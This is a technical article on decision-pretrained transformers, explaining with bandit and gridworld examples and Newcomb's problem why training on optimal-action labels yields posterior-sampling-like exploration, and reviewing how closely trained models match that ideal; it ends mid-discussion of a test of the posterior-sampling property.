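# Decision-pretrained transformers: exploration learned from optimal-action labels, and what it implies for inherited decision dispositions

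## Background: bandits, exploration, in-context learning and two decision theories

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network trained on labelled examples to predict the best action in a decision problem. Each example pairs a record of actions and rewards from one problem with the best action for that problem. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and reported that the network explores "despite not being explicitly trained to explore". In a new problem, where it can't know the best action in advance, it tries several actions and settles on one as the rewards come in, even though none of its training labels show an action taken to gather information.

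The oddity matters beyond the method itself because people who want to predict how a trained system will behave often start with its training data. Judging how well that works here requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, and from the philosophy of rational choice.

### Bandits, regret and exploration

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which a learner has to explore. It is named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard version. In each of T rounds, a player pulls one of K arms. Each arm has its own fixed probability, unknown to the player, of yielding a reward of 1, and otherwise yields 0. The player wants to collect as much reward as possible over the T rounds. The arms could also be banner advertisements on a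 website, with clicks as the rewards.

In each round, the player receives a reward only from the arm they pull and learns nothing about the others. This creates the conflict between exploration and exploitation. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes it as a balance between staying with the option that has given the best rewards so far and trying others that might give better rewards in future.

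Regret measures how well a player handles this conflict. The regret after T rounds is the sum of μ* − μ(t) over those rounds, where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(t) is the average payoff of the arm the player pulls in round t. A player who keeps pulling an arm whose average payoff is 0.2 below the best arm's adds 0.2 to the regret every round, so regret grows linearly. A good learner's regret grows much more slowly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the optimal growth rate as √(AT) for A arms and T rounds. With four arms and 10,000 rounds, that is about 200, or 0.02 per round, up to a constant factor.

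Greedy choice, which always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, does not reach that rate. Russo and colleagues show how it can get stuck on a worse arm. Suppose three arms pay with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the player initially expects 0.5 from each. If the worst arm pays on its first two pulls, its estimate rises above 0.5 and the player pulls it again. The estimate then approaches the true 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the player may never try the two better arms. Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods avoid this by scoring each arm at the highest payoff rate that is plausible given the data, which raises the scores of arms with few trials.

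### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, usually called Thompson sampling in bandit problems, is another way to explore. It dates to a 1933 proposal for assigning treatments in clinical trials. The player starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the tasks it might be facing, and uses Bayes' rule to update it into a posterior as rewards arrive. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes three steps: form the posterior, draw one task from it at random, and take the action that would be best if that task were the real one. In a bandit, the player then records the reward and repeats the steps.

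An example from Russo and colleagues shows how the random draw in posterior sampling produces exploration. A player has pulled arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with two successes. Greedy choice would almost always pull arm 1 from now on. But if the player began by treating every payoff rate as equally likely, the belief about arm 3 is a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 4 (one plus the successes, one plus the failures). Its mean is only a little above 0.4, but it is wide enough that a rate drawn from it beats the rate drawn for arm 1 about 18 per cent of the time. Posterior sampling therefore pulls arm 3 with probability 0.18 and arm 1 with probability 0.82. It rarely pulls arm 2, which has almost no chance of being the best.

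Those figures are also the probabilities, given the record, that each arm is the best one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines Thompson sampling as choosing each action with the probability that it is optimal. This method needs no separate exploration bonus or schedule, because the player spreads its choices less as it becomes more confident about which arm is best. The explanation of DPT's behaviour will rely on the figures being equal to these probabilities.

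Russo and colleagues warn that the player draws a plausible payoff *rate* for each arm, not a plausible payout for the next round. A player who drew payouts instead would see arm 2 pay and arm 1 fail in 16 per cent of draws (0.4 × 0.4), even after thousands of pulls had shown arm 2 to be worse.

In a bandit, a pull changes only what the player knows. In most tasks, actions also affect the state the player faces next, and reinforcement learning usually models these tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, a rule for rewards, a starting distribution over states and, in the version that Lee and colleagues use, a fixed number of steps per episode. A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities over them, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A bandit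 is an MDP with one state and one step per episode.

Dark Room is an MDP problem that recurs in this literature. An agent moves around a small square grid, knows its own coordinates and earns a reward only at a goal it cannot see. Each goal location defines a separate task. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one goal from the locations its record has not ruled out, walks straight there and then updates its belief. Regret here is the difference between the optimal policy's reward and the agent's, summed over episodes. The exact posterior is easy to compute for this grid, but Lee and colleagues note that maintaining one over MDPs is computationally intractable in general, which is one reason to want a network that approximates posterior sampling in a single pass.

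### Learning with fixed weights

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and an optimiser ordinarily adjusts its network's weights based on the reward. After training, a DPT's weights stay fixed and only its input grows. A short program that reads a list of pulls and payouts and prints the arm with the highest average payout works in a similar way. Nobody edits the program between rounds, but its answers change and generally improve because its input is longer each time.

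A transformer can serve as that program. Its attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the output at the end depends on the whole record. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a learning algorithm as a policy with a long memory, that is, a function from histories to probabilities over actions. Training a network to compute such a function therefore trains it to be a learner. The paper calls this kind of learning "in-context" and the ordinary kind "in-weights".

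*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a hypothesis that the network runs some reinforcement-learning algorithm in its forward pass, the single computation from input to output. The measurable behavior is "in-context improvement", better performance as the relevant context gets longer. The survey mentions a simpler possibility for older systems, which did well only on tasks close to their training tasks. Such a network may identify which training tasks the new one resembles and act as though it were in one of those. The two kinds of network could behave alike on tasks close to the training tasks and differently on others.

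Some of the mechanics are open to exact analysis. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, study an attention layer followed by an ordinary feed-forward network with first weight matrix W. Write A(x) for the attention output on a query x alone, and A(C, x) for the output when a context C comes before it. The block with the context computes exactly what it would have computed without the context if W had first changed by

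ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

Multiplying W + ΔW by A(x) gives W · A(C, x), which proves the result in this simple case. The context thus has the same effect as a small edit to the weights, although the stored weights never change. The identity holds for any weights, including random ones before training, so it cannot by itself explain why the implied edit would be useful. Dherin and colleagues come closer to explaining this in a simplified model with linear attention, where they choose the weights by hand so that the context has the effect of one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem. This shows that a transformer can implement a learning rule, but it doesn't establish which rule training will produce.

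Training does not always produce the same mechanism for in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The networks fell into four regimes, depending on whether they memorised the training chains or generalised beyond them, and whether they relied on the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. Distinct subcircuits carried out the computations.

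Most of the evidence discussed below about in-context reinforcement learning comes from two training methods, one of which produces decision-pretrained transformers (DPTs). To train a DPT, researchers draw a task from a distribution, run some policy in it to produce a context of actions and rewards, and train the transformer to predict the task's optimal action from that context. In a new task, the model starts with an empty context, samples an action from its predicted probabilities, adds the action and its reward to the context, and predicts again.

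Laskin and colleagues' algorithm distillation (AD) trains a transformer on the actions of other learners. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm runs separately on many tasks, and the transformer learns to predict each action in the saved histories from what came before. Because the source agents perform poorly at first and then improve, the transformer must track their improvement as well as their current policy to predict accurately.

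### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

In all the tasks so far, the payoffs don't depend on what anyone expects the agent to do. They do in a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent knows all this.

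| What the predictor forecast | Payoff for the opaque box alone | Payoff for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box then has an expected value of $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of $101,000 (a tenth of $1,001,000 plus nine tenths of $1,000), so the agent takes one box.

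Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it can cause. The contents of the opaque box are already settled, so the agent's choice can't change them. If the agent believes the box is full with probability p, taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends taking both.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, reduce the disagreement to one term. When evaluating an act a, EDT weights each hidden state s (here, the contents of the box) by P(s | a), whereas CDT weights it by P(s). The theories can therefore diverge whenever an act is evidence about something it does not cause. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box even when the predictor is barely better than chance, as long as its accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

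Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard reply, that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality, and that the one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes. Other cases count against EDT. Everitt and colleagues retell one in which a parasite makes its hosts both fond of cats and unwell. Stroking a kitten is pleasant and cannot cause infection, but it is evidence of infection, so under EDT it is the wrong choice.

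Some defenders of EDT answer that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has any evidence her act could supply, so EDT gives her the same advice as CDT, even in Newcomb's problem. Critics object that not every agent knows herself that well. The dispute is still open. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* gives 39.0 and 31.2 per cent for 2020.

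As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational, before the predictor makes its prediction, to cultivate a *disposition* to take one box, and still hold that taking both is the rational act once the boxes are on the table. Training is similar to this cultivation in that it produces a disposition before any particular choice comes up, but the people who do the training may never have considered the choices on which the two theories disagree.

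In an ordinary bandit, CDT and EDT give the same advice. Once the player has taken the record into account, choosing the next pull gives no further evidence about the payoff rates, so P(s | a) equals P(s). Labels from such tasks therefore cannot show which theory a model will follow in a Newcomb-like environment, where rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's action or policy. Even within bandits, the labels are an incomplete guide to what a model learns. They include no examples of exploration, and the natural theoretical account of where exploration comes from, posterior sampling, is only approximately true of real networks. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that trained DPTs fail tests of exact posterior sampling even when their performance closely tracks it. This raises the question of what anyone can predict about a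 system's choices when the procedure it learns can differ in this way from what its labels show.

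## Why predicting the best action produces exploration

DPT training is ordinary supervised learning, but with labels that depend on information the network never receives. Each label is the best action in one particular task, while the network gets only a record from that task, and the same record could usually have come from other tasks too. The network does best by spreading its prediction over the best actions of all these possible tasks. An agent that samples from this prediction will therefore try several actions.

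### How researchers train the network

Lee and colleagues build each training example from four random draws. They pick a task τ from the training distribution. They run some policy in that task and save the result as a context D, a list of transitions that each hold a state, an action, the next state and the reward. They pick a query state s, independently of D. Finally, they take the action that the task's optimal policy chooses in s and use it as the label a*. The probability of the whole combination is

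P(τ, D, s, a*) = P(τ) · P(D | τ) · P(s) · π*_τ(a* | s),

where π*_τ is the optimal policy of task τ. The network receives s and D and has to predict a*. It does not receive τ.

A bandit has only one state, so s is constant. The basic bandit experiment used five arms whose average payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 1, with normally distributed noise around them. A program generated the contexts by choosing arms at random for up to 500 pulls, at frequencies that varied between contexts. The label was the arm with the highest average payoff, which the program could look up because it had created the task. In Dark Room, the contexts came from random movement over 100 steps, and the label was a move towards the goal, first up or down until the agent was level with it, then left or right. Neither data set contains examples of an agent searching on purpose.

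The network, with weights θ, turns a query state and a context into a probability for each action. Write D_j for the first j transitions of D, and M_θ(a | s, D_j) for the probability the network gives to action a. The loss on one example is

−Σ_j log M_θ(a* | s, D_j),

and training adjusts θ to make the average loss small. The label stays the same as the prefix grows, so the network has to predict the best action after one transition, after two, and so on up to the full record. All these predictions come from a single pass, because the output at position j depends only on the query state and the first j transitions. Lee and colleagues start the sum at j = 1. Starting it at j = 0, the empty prefix, makes the same loss cover the first action in a new task, when the model has no record to go on.

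### Why the best prediction is a posterior

Take a bandit, so that s drops out, and fix one context d. Tasks with different best arms can produce the same d, so the examples that contain it carry different labels. Let p(a) be the share of those examples whose label is a. The network gets the same input in all of them and so must give the same output, a single set of probabilities q. Its average loss on them is

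−Σ_a p(a) log q(a) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a) + Σ_a p(a) log (p(a) / q(a)).

The first term on the right does not depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from p. Because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

Σ_a p(a) log (q(a) / p(a)) ≤ Σ_a (q(a) − p(a)) ≤ 0,

where the sums run over the actions that occur as labels. The divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p. The lowest possible loss on d therefore comes from outputting the label shares themselves. The same holds for every other context, so a function that can give any output for any context gets the lowest total loss by doing this everywhere. That function is the loss minimiser.

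Splitting the examples by task shows what the label shares are:

p(a) = Σ_τ P(τ | d) · π*_τ(a), with P(τ | d) proportional to P(τ) · P(d | τ).

If each task has a single best arm, π*_τ(a) is 1 in the tasks where a is best and 0 in the rest. The sum is then the total posterior probability of the tasks where a is best, so p(a) is the probability, given the record, that a is the optimal action.

Posterior sampling draws a task from the posterior and pulls that task's best arm, so it pulls arm a with exactly this probability. An agent that samples its action from the loss minimiser's output chooses each arm with the same probability, without drawing a task.

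The proof concerns only the network's outputs. A network could match the action probabilities of posterior sampling without forming a posterior or drawing a task from it, even though *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* describes DPT training as teaching the network "implicit" posterior sampling. Chen and colleagues therefore count a transformer as a posterior sampler if its action probabilities have the right form, whatever happens inside it.

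*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) proves a more general version in which the labels come from any expert, including one with access to the hidden task. The loss minimiser is then the expert's choice averaged over everything missing from the network's input, given what the input contains. If the expert is a learning algorithm working from the same record, there is nothing to average over, and the minimiser copies the algorithm. If the expert knows the task and names its best action, the average is posterior sampling, so on this account a DPT explores because the source of its labels has information that its input lacks.

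### An example with two possible worlds

Suppose a bandit has two arms and two possible tasks, world A and world B. Arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.5 in both worlds. Arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.9 in world A and 0.1 in world B. World A accounts for 40 per cent of the training examples. The label is always the better arm, which is arm 2 in world A and arm 1 in world B.

With an empty context, the network receives the same input for every example, and the label is arm 2 in 40 per cent of them. The ideal model therefore gives arm 2 a probability of 0.40, for an average loss of 0.673 (using natural logarithms). A more decisive prediction has a higher average loss. For example, a model that gave arm 2 a probability of 0.01 would have almost no loss in world B but a loss of log 100, or about 4.6, in world A, for an average of 1.85.

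A success on arm 2 is nine times as likely in world A as in world B, so each success multiplies the odds of world A by nine. Each failure divides them by nine, since failures are nine times as likely in world B. Results from arm 1 don't change the odds, because arm 1 succeeds equally often in both worlds.

| Record so far | Odds of world A to world B | Ideal probability of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, or pulls of arm 1 only | 2 : 3 | 0.40 |
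| One success on arm 2 | 6 : 1 | 0.857 |
| One failure on arm 2 | 2 : 27 | 0.069 |
| One success and one failure on arm 2 | 2 : 3 | 0.40 |
| Two failures on arm 2 | 2 : 243 | 0.008 |

The figure after one success, for instance, is 0.4 × 0.9 divided by (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 0.36/0.42.

A greedy player who knew both worlds and their probabilities would expect 0.42 from arm 2 and 0.5 from arm 1, and would pull arm 1. Arm 1's results could never change those estimates, so the player would keep pulling it and, in world A, lose 0.4 per round. An agent that always took the model's most probable action would do the same. The agent that samples from the ideal model pulls arm 2 with probability 0.40 in every round until it has tried it once. The chance that it has not tried arm 2 after ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

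In world A, the first pull of arm 2 usually succeeds, and the probability of pulling it again rises to 0.857. In world B, the first pull usually fails, and the probability drops to 0.069. The exploration fades because, as the record grows, the training examples that match it increasingly share the same label.

### Keeping to one plan for a whole episode

In a Markov decision process, posterior sampling requires consistency across actions as well as the right probability for each one. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) analyses the standard method, in which the agent draws one task per episode and follows that task's optimal policy throughout. A DPT, as Lee and colleagues deploy it, samples a new action at every step and adds to its context only after the episode ends. Taken alone, each action has the probability it would have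 if the agent had just drawn a task, but successive actions may suit different tasks.

Russo and colleagues use a chain of states to show how much this can matter. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is N steps away at one of the two ends, each equally likely. An agent that draws once per episode picks an end and walks straight there, which reveals where the reward is, so one episode is enough. An agent that draws again at every step moves left or right at random. If each end is ten steps away and an episode lasts ten steps, it reaches an end in only 1 episode in 512. The number of episodes it needs grows as 2^N. *Better Optimism By Bayes* has an easier chain, in which the episode continues until the agent finds the reward.

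Even there, *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that redrawing a direction at each step is much slower than committing to one. A random walk from the middle takes about N² steps to reach an end, while a committed agent takes N.

To prove an exact result, Lee and colleagues therefore change the training. They add a second list to the network's input, which pairs some states with the optimal action in each of them for the task at hand. Call it ξ. Making it requires no interaction with the environment, because the program picks the states at random and looks up the actions. In deployment, ξ holds the states the agent has visited so far in the current episode and the actions it took there. The loss minimiser then weights tasks by

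P(τ | D, ξ), which is proportional to P(τ | D) · Π_i π*_τ(a_i | s_i).

If each state has one optimal action, the product is zero for any task in which one of the listed actions would have been a mistake, so those tasks no longer affect the prediction. Suppose the agent's first sampled step in the chain goes right. In training, a list that contains a step to the right comes only from tasks with the reward at the right-hand end. The agent's own actions therefore record which end it sampled, and the model predicts "right" with certainty until the end of the chain.

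These actions are evidence about which task the agent is acting as if it were in, not which task it is actually in, because ξ contains no rewards and its training states come from the same distribution for every task. After the episode, the agent's observations are added to D and change the posterior for the next episode.

Lee and colleagues did not use the second list in their experiments. They call the original DPT a "practically convenient approximation" for decision processes and say that the exact version leaves some awkward design choices open. How much harm the approximation does depends on the task. In a ten-by-ten Dark Room where every square is equally likely to hold the goal, an ideal model trained the practical way starts in the bottom corner and moves up with probability 0.9, because nine of the ten rows lie above it. By the sixth row, it moves up with probability 0.4 and down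 with probability 0.5, so it goes back and forth around the middle of the room, whereas a posterior sampler would walk straight to one square. It still visits new squares, so the approximation does far less harm here than in the chain. Russo and colleagues likewise find that redrawing at every step does less harm in their chain when the agent starts with a vaguer prior, though it remains worse than drawing once per episode.

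### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

With the second list in place, Lee and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that the trained network and the posterior sampler behave identically over whole episodes, provided that the sampler uses the training distribution over tasks as its prior. For any task and any record D from it, every possible sequence of states and actions in the next episode has the same probability under both.

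The proof is by induction over the steps of the episode. The argument for bandits covers the first action. If the two agents match up to some step, then the sampler's draw, given the actions so far, has the distribution P(τ | D, ξ). The network learned to average over this same distribution, so the next actions match too. The real environment's transition probabilities affect both agents equally and cancel out.

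The theorem makes three assumptions. First, the network fits the training distribution exactly, so its output equals the true conditional probability of the label for every input. Second, the training data has enough coverage that every input the agent might meet has some chance of appearing in training. Third, the contexts satisfy compliance, meaning the recorded actions depend only on what had been observed and not on hidden knowledge of the task.

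The exact fit is the most demanding of these. Lee and colleagues offer a "cursory justification" for it. If the set of functions the network can represent is finite and includes the right one, the average squared error of the best-fitting function is at most 8 log(|F|/δ)/N with probability 1 − δ, where |F| is the number of functions and N is the number of training examples. The error therefore approaches zero as the data grows. But this is an average over the training contexts, and a deployed model generates its own, which Lee and colleagues list among the sources of mismatch between training and deployment.

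Lin and colleagues replace the exact fit with a bound for finite data. If rewards are at most 1 in size, the gap in total reward over T rounds between the trained model and Thompson sampling is at most a constant times

T² · √R · (√(log(𝒩T/δ)/n) + √ε).

Here n is the number of training records, 𝒩 measures how many distinguishable functions the network can express, and ε measures how far the best of them is from Thompson sampling. R measures how much the training records differ from those Thompson sampling would produce. It equals 1 if Thompson sampling collected the records, but can be as large as K^T if a program chose uniformly at random among K arms for T rounds. For five arms and ten rounds, K^T is almost ten million. Random contexts lead to the same loss minimiser as good ones, but this bound may require vastly more of them for the same guarantee.

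The architecture is less of an obstacle, since Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer can approximate Thompson sampling in linear bandits with a number of layers that grows roughly as √T. Whether training finds weights that do this is an empirical question.

### What the theorem implies about regret

If the network behaves like a posterior sampler, it inherits the regret bounds that others have proved for posterior sampling. For a decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Osband and colleagues show that expected regret after T steps in total is at most of order H·S·√(AT), ignoring logarithms. K episodes contain KH steps, and substituting KH for T gives H^{3/2}·S·√(AK). Lee and colleagues' Corollary 6.2 carries this over to the network:

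expected regret over K episodes ≤ Õ(C · H^{3/2} · S · √(AK)),

where Õ means "of this order, ignoring logarithms". The average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√K, so a hundred times as many episodes cut it to a tenth.

The proof by Osband and colleagues also explains why random draws are an efficient way to explore. Given the history at the start of an episode, the process the agent draws and the real process have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both on average. The agent's expected regret in the episode therefore equals the expected gap between what its policy would earn in the drawn process and what it earns in the real one. A large gap means that the draw was wrong about the states the policy visits. The agent is collecting data on those same states, so it cannot keep losing much reward without learning something that makes the same mistake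 less likely.

The factor C accounts for deployment on a different mix of tasks. It is an upper limit on how many times more common any task is in deployment than in training. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) derives the same kind of factor for an agent that acts on a wrong prior. If world A in the two-armed example made up 40 per cent of tasks in training and 80 per cent in deployment, C would be 2. If deployment included a task that never appeared in training, no finite C would exist and the corollary would give no guarantee.

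Corollary 6.3 is about linear bandits, in which the arms are related. Each arm a has a fixed list of d numbers, φ(a), and each task has its own hidden list, θ. The arm's average payoff is the sum of the products of matching entries. Lee and colleagues assume the contexts come from a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. The standard regret bound for that algorithm is Õ(√(|A|K)) over K rounds, where |A| is the number of arms. A DPT trained on these contexts has a bound of Õ(d√K), which does not depend on the number of arms.

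An extreme case shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose d is 1 and there are a hundred arms, so every arm's payoff is a fixed multiple of one hidden number. The best arm is the one with the largest multiple if the hidden number is positive, and the one with the smallest if it is negative. The algorithm that collects the data assumes the arms are unrelated, so it learns nothing about the other 99 from pulling one and has to try them all. Only two arms ever appear as labels, so the loss minimiser gives the other 98 a probability of zero from the start. It also uses a pull of any arm as evidence about the hidden number.

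The trained model does not inherit the collecting algorithm's mistaken beliefs. Those beliefs affect which arms appear in the contexts, but the labels come from the true tasks, and a payout from arm 7 is the same evidence regardless of why the algorithm pulled it. If compliance holds and there is enough coverage, the loss minimiser is the same whichever algorithm collected the contexts.

The comparison of the two bounds is weaker than this reasoning. Both are upper limits, so a lower one for the DPT does not by itself prove that the DPT does better. The DPT's bound is also lower only when d is less than √|A|. In Lee and colleagues' linear experiment, with ten arms, d is 2 and √|A| is about 3.2, a difference that constants and logarithms could easily outweigh.

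### Where the exploration comes from

Each label is the action that someone who already knew the task would take. Such a person has no need to gather information, so none of the labels is an exploratory action. In the two-world bandit, no example from world B has arm 2 as its label, yet an ideal model deployed in world B pulls arm 2 in its first round with probability 0.40.

The same behaviour minimises the loss, which compares the model's output with the labels of all the examples that share a context. When the context is empty, 40 per cent of those examples come from world A. The labels vary across tasks that are indistinguishable given the record, and this variation produces exploration only when the agent samples its action from the model's output.

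The learned procedure therefore doesn't match the individual labels, but it does match the training target as a whole, which includes the loss. Although the labels, read one at a time, suggest a model that only exploits, someone who worked out the loss minimiser and knew that the agent would sample from it could have predicted the exploration before training.

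## How closely trained models match posterior sampling

Theorem 1 applies to a network that fits its training distribution exactly, which no real network does. Most researchers who have compared trained DPTs with posterior sampling have measured reward or regret, and DPTs do well on those measures. Chen and colleagues tested the action probabilities instead, and their networks failed almost every test. How much these failures matter depends on the size of the deviations and on what the tests assume about the rewards.

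### Regret in bandits

Lee and colleagues trained a small, four-layer transformer on the five-armed bandits described above. The noise around each arm's average payoff had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is large when all the averages lie between 0 and 1. They ran the network in 200 new bandits for 500 rounds each, sampling its actions. Its regret was about the same as that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

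The Thompson sampler in this comparison differed slightly from the one in Theorem 1. Lee and colleagues gave it a normal prior instead of the training distribution. The prior had the same mean (1/2) and variance (1/12) as that distribution, but it also allowed averages below 0 and above 1.

They also gave the network fixed records from new bandits and had it choose one arm for each. It did about as well as Thompson sampling and better than greedy choice, which can pick an arm just because its few pulls happened to give high rewards. The network took its most probable action in this test, so the result shows that it usually ranks a good arm first, but not that its probabilities are right. Without further training, the same network also handled noise levels it had not seen in training and rewards of only 0 or 1.

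In the linear bandits, the trained DPT had much lower regret than the Thompson sampler that collected its training records, which treated the arms as unrelated. Its regret was close to that of LinUCB, a version of UCB that is given the fixed numbers φ(a) for each arm, while the DPT had to learn the structure from its training examples. This fits the argument that a DPT does not inherit the mistaken assumptions of the algorithm that collected its records. But Lee and colleagues did not include a Thompson sampler that uses φ(a), so the experiment does not show how close the DPT came to the posterior sampler for these tasks.

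### Goals the network never trained on

In Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained the network on 80 of the 100 goal squares and tested it on the other 20. They gave it records of random movement, which had earned an average reward of 1.1 over 100 steps. The network earned 61.5 when acting on those records. An agent that knew the goal's location would earn at least 83, even with the goal in the farthest corner.

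Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a record without a visit to the goal can only rule squares out. When a record included a visit, the network went straight to the goal. With an expert's record as its context, it was close to optimal. Starting from an empty context, it found the goals faster on average than a model trained by algorithm distillation. Performance dropped when Lee and colleagues cut the data set to 10,000 examples, but changed little when they varied the number of layers.

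The network's success on the held-out goals departs from the behavior of the sampler in Theorem 1, whose prior would contain only the 80 training goals. If that sampler received a record with a reward on one of the other 20 squares, the record would have probability zero under every task in its prior, so Bayes' rule would not define a posterior. The network behaved more like a sampler whose prior covers the whole room, which the theorem does not guarantee.

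### Noisier rewards

A DPT performs worse under other changes in the tasks. Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, trained DPTs on two datasets of three-armed bandits and tested them on 1,000 new bandits at each of several noise levels. In the "ideal" dataset, the variance of the rewards ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and the policy that collected the records put a fifth of its weight on the best arm and chose the rest at random. In the "tricky" dataset, the variance was always 0.1 and the best arm received four fifths of the weight.

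Regret rose with the variance for both training sets. Some of that rise would happen to any learner, because noisier rewards carry less information. To see how much was avoidable, Yang and Chen compared the DPT with a modified version. They trained a second network to predict each arm's average payoff, gave its predictions to the policy network as extra input, and changed the policy's loss to

−log π(a* | D) − λ · Σ_a π(a | D) · (μ̂(a) − μ(a))²,

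where μ̂(a) is the predicted payoff of arm a, μ(a) is the true one and λ sets the strength of the new term. This term lowers the loss when the policy gives probability to arms whose payoffs the second network predicts badly. The modified model's regret rose more slowly than the DPT's, especially after training on the tricky set, although its advantage shrank again in the noisiest bandits.

A perfect posterior sampler for the tricky set would also have had trouble, because it would assume a reward variance of 0.1. After ten pulls of an arm, it would take the standard error of the observed average to be 0.1 (the square root of 0.1/10). If the true variance were 0.9, the standard error would be 0.3, so the sampler would often settle on an arm too early. The collecting policy also favoured the best arm in both training sets, which breaks compliance, so Theorem 1 does not apply to either. The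 high regret is a weakness of the DPTs, but it isn't evidence that they failed to learn their training target.

### A larger model

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 928 million parameters and 209 training tasks in ten domains, including robotic manipulation, driving and the control of heating and cooling in buildings. Many of these tasks need continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, so the model can't list a probability for each action. It transforms random noise step by step into an action, which lets it sample from complicated distributions.

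Polubarov and colleagues held back 46 tasks from the same domains and scored the model on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of the agent that supplied the training labels. With demonstrations in its context, the model scored 102 in the driving domain, 100 and 92 in two others, and 78 in a fourth. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well starting with an empty context as it did with demonstrations. It did worse in the other two, which both involve robotic manipulation, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to explore a new task "remain[s] limited".

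They also looked for signs of posterior sampling. They fixed one observation, gave the model 0, 10, 100 or 500 steps of demonstrations, and drew 100 actions each time. The actions spread widely when the context was empty and clustered tightly when it was long. They call this consistent with posterior sampling, but many other kinds of model would show the same pattern, including one that copied the demonstrator and a greedy learner that added less and less random noise.

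### What a posterior sampler must do

Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard. They count a model as a posterior sampler if there is some prior over a hidden parameter θ, and some rule K(a | θ) for choosing actions, such that for every record D

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) · p(θ | D) dθ.

Here π(a | D) is the model's probability for action a, and p(θ | D) is the posterior that follows from the prior. The rule K can't depend on the record. If K always picks the best arm for θ, the formula describes Thompson sampling. The definition allows any prior, so a model with the wrong prior can still satisfy it. It also allows other choices of K, such as imitating an imperfect policy.

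Two records that lead to the same posterior must then lead to the same action probabilities. In the two-world bandit, one success and one failure on arm 2, in either order, leave the odds unchanged. The posterior depends only on each arm's number of pulls and total reward, which together form a sufficient statistic.

When the noise is normal and its variance σ² is known, the same summary is enough. Suppose an arm has paid 0.4 and 0.6 in one record, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. For n rewards r_i with mean r̄, the probability of the rewards depends on the arm's average payoff μ only through

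Σ_i (r_i − μ)² = Σ_i (r_i − r̄)² + n(r̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right does not involve μ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Both records have n = 2 and r̄ = 0.5, so they give the same posterior. The wider spread in the second record would not affect a posterior sampler.

Chen and colleagues changed records in two ways that preserve each arm's number of pulls and total reward. "Sort" orders the pulls from lowest to highest reward. "Replace" keeps the order of the arms but swaps each arm's rewards for new random ones with the same average.

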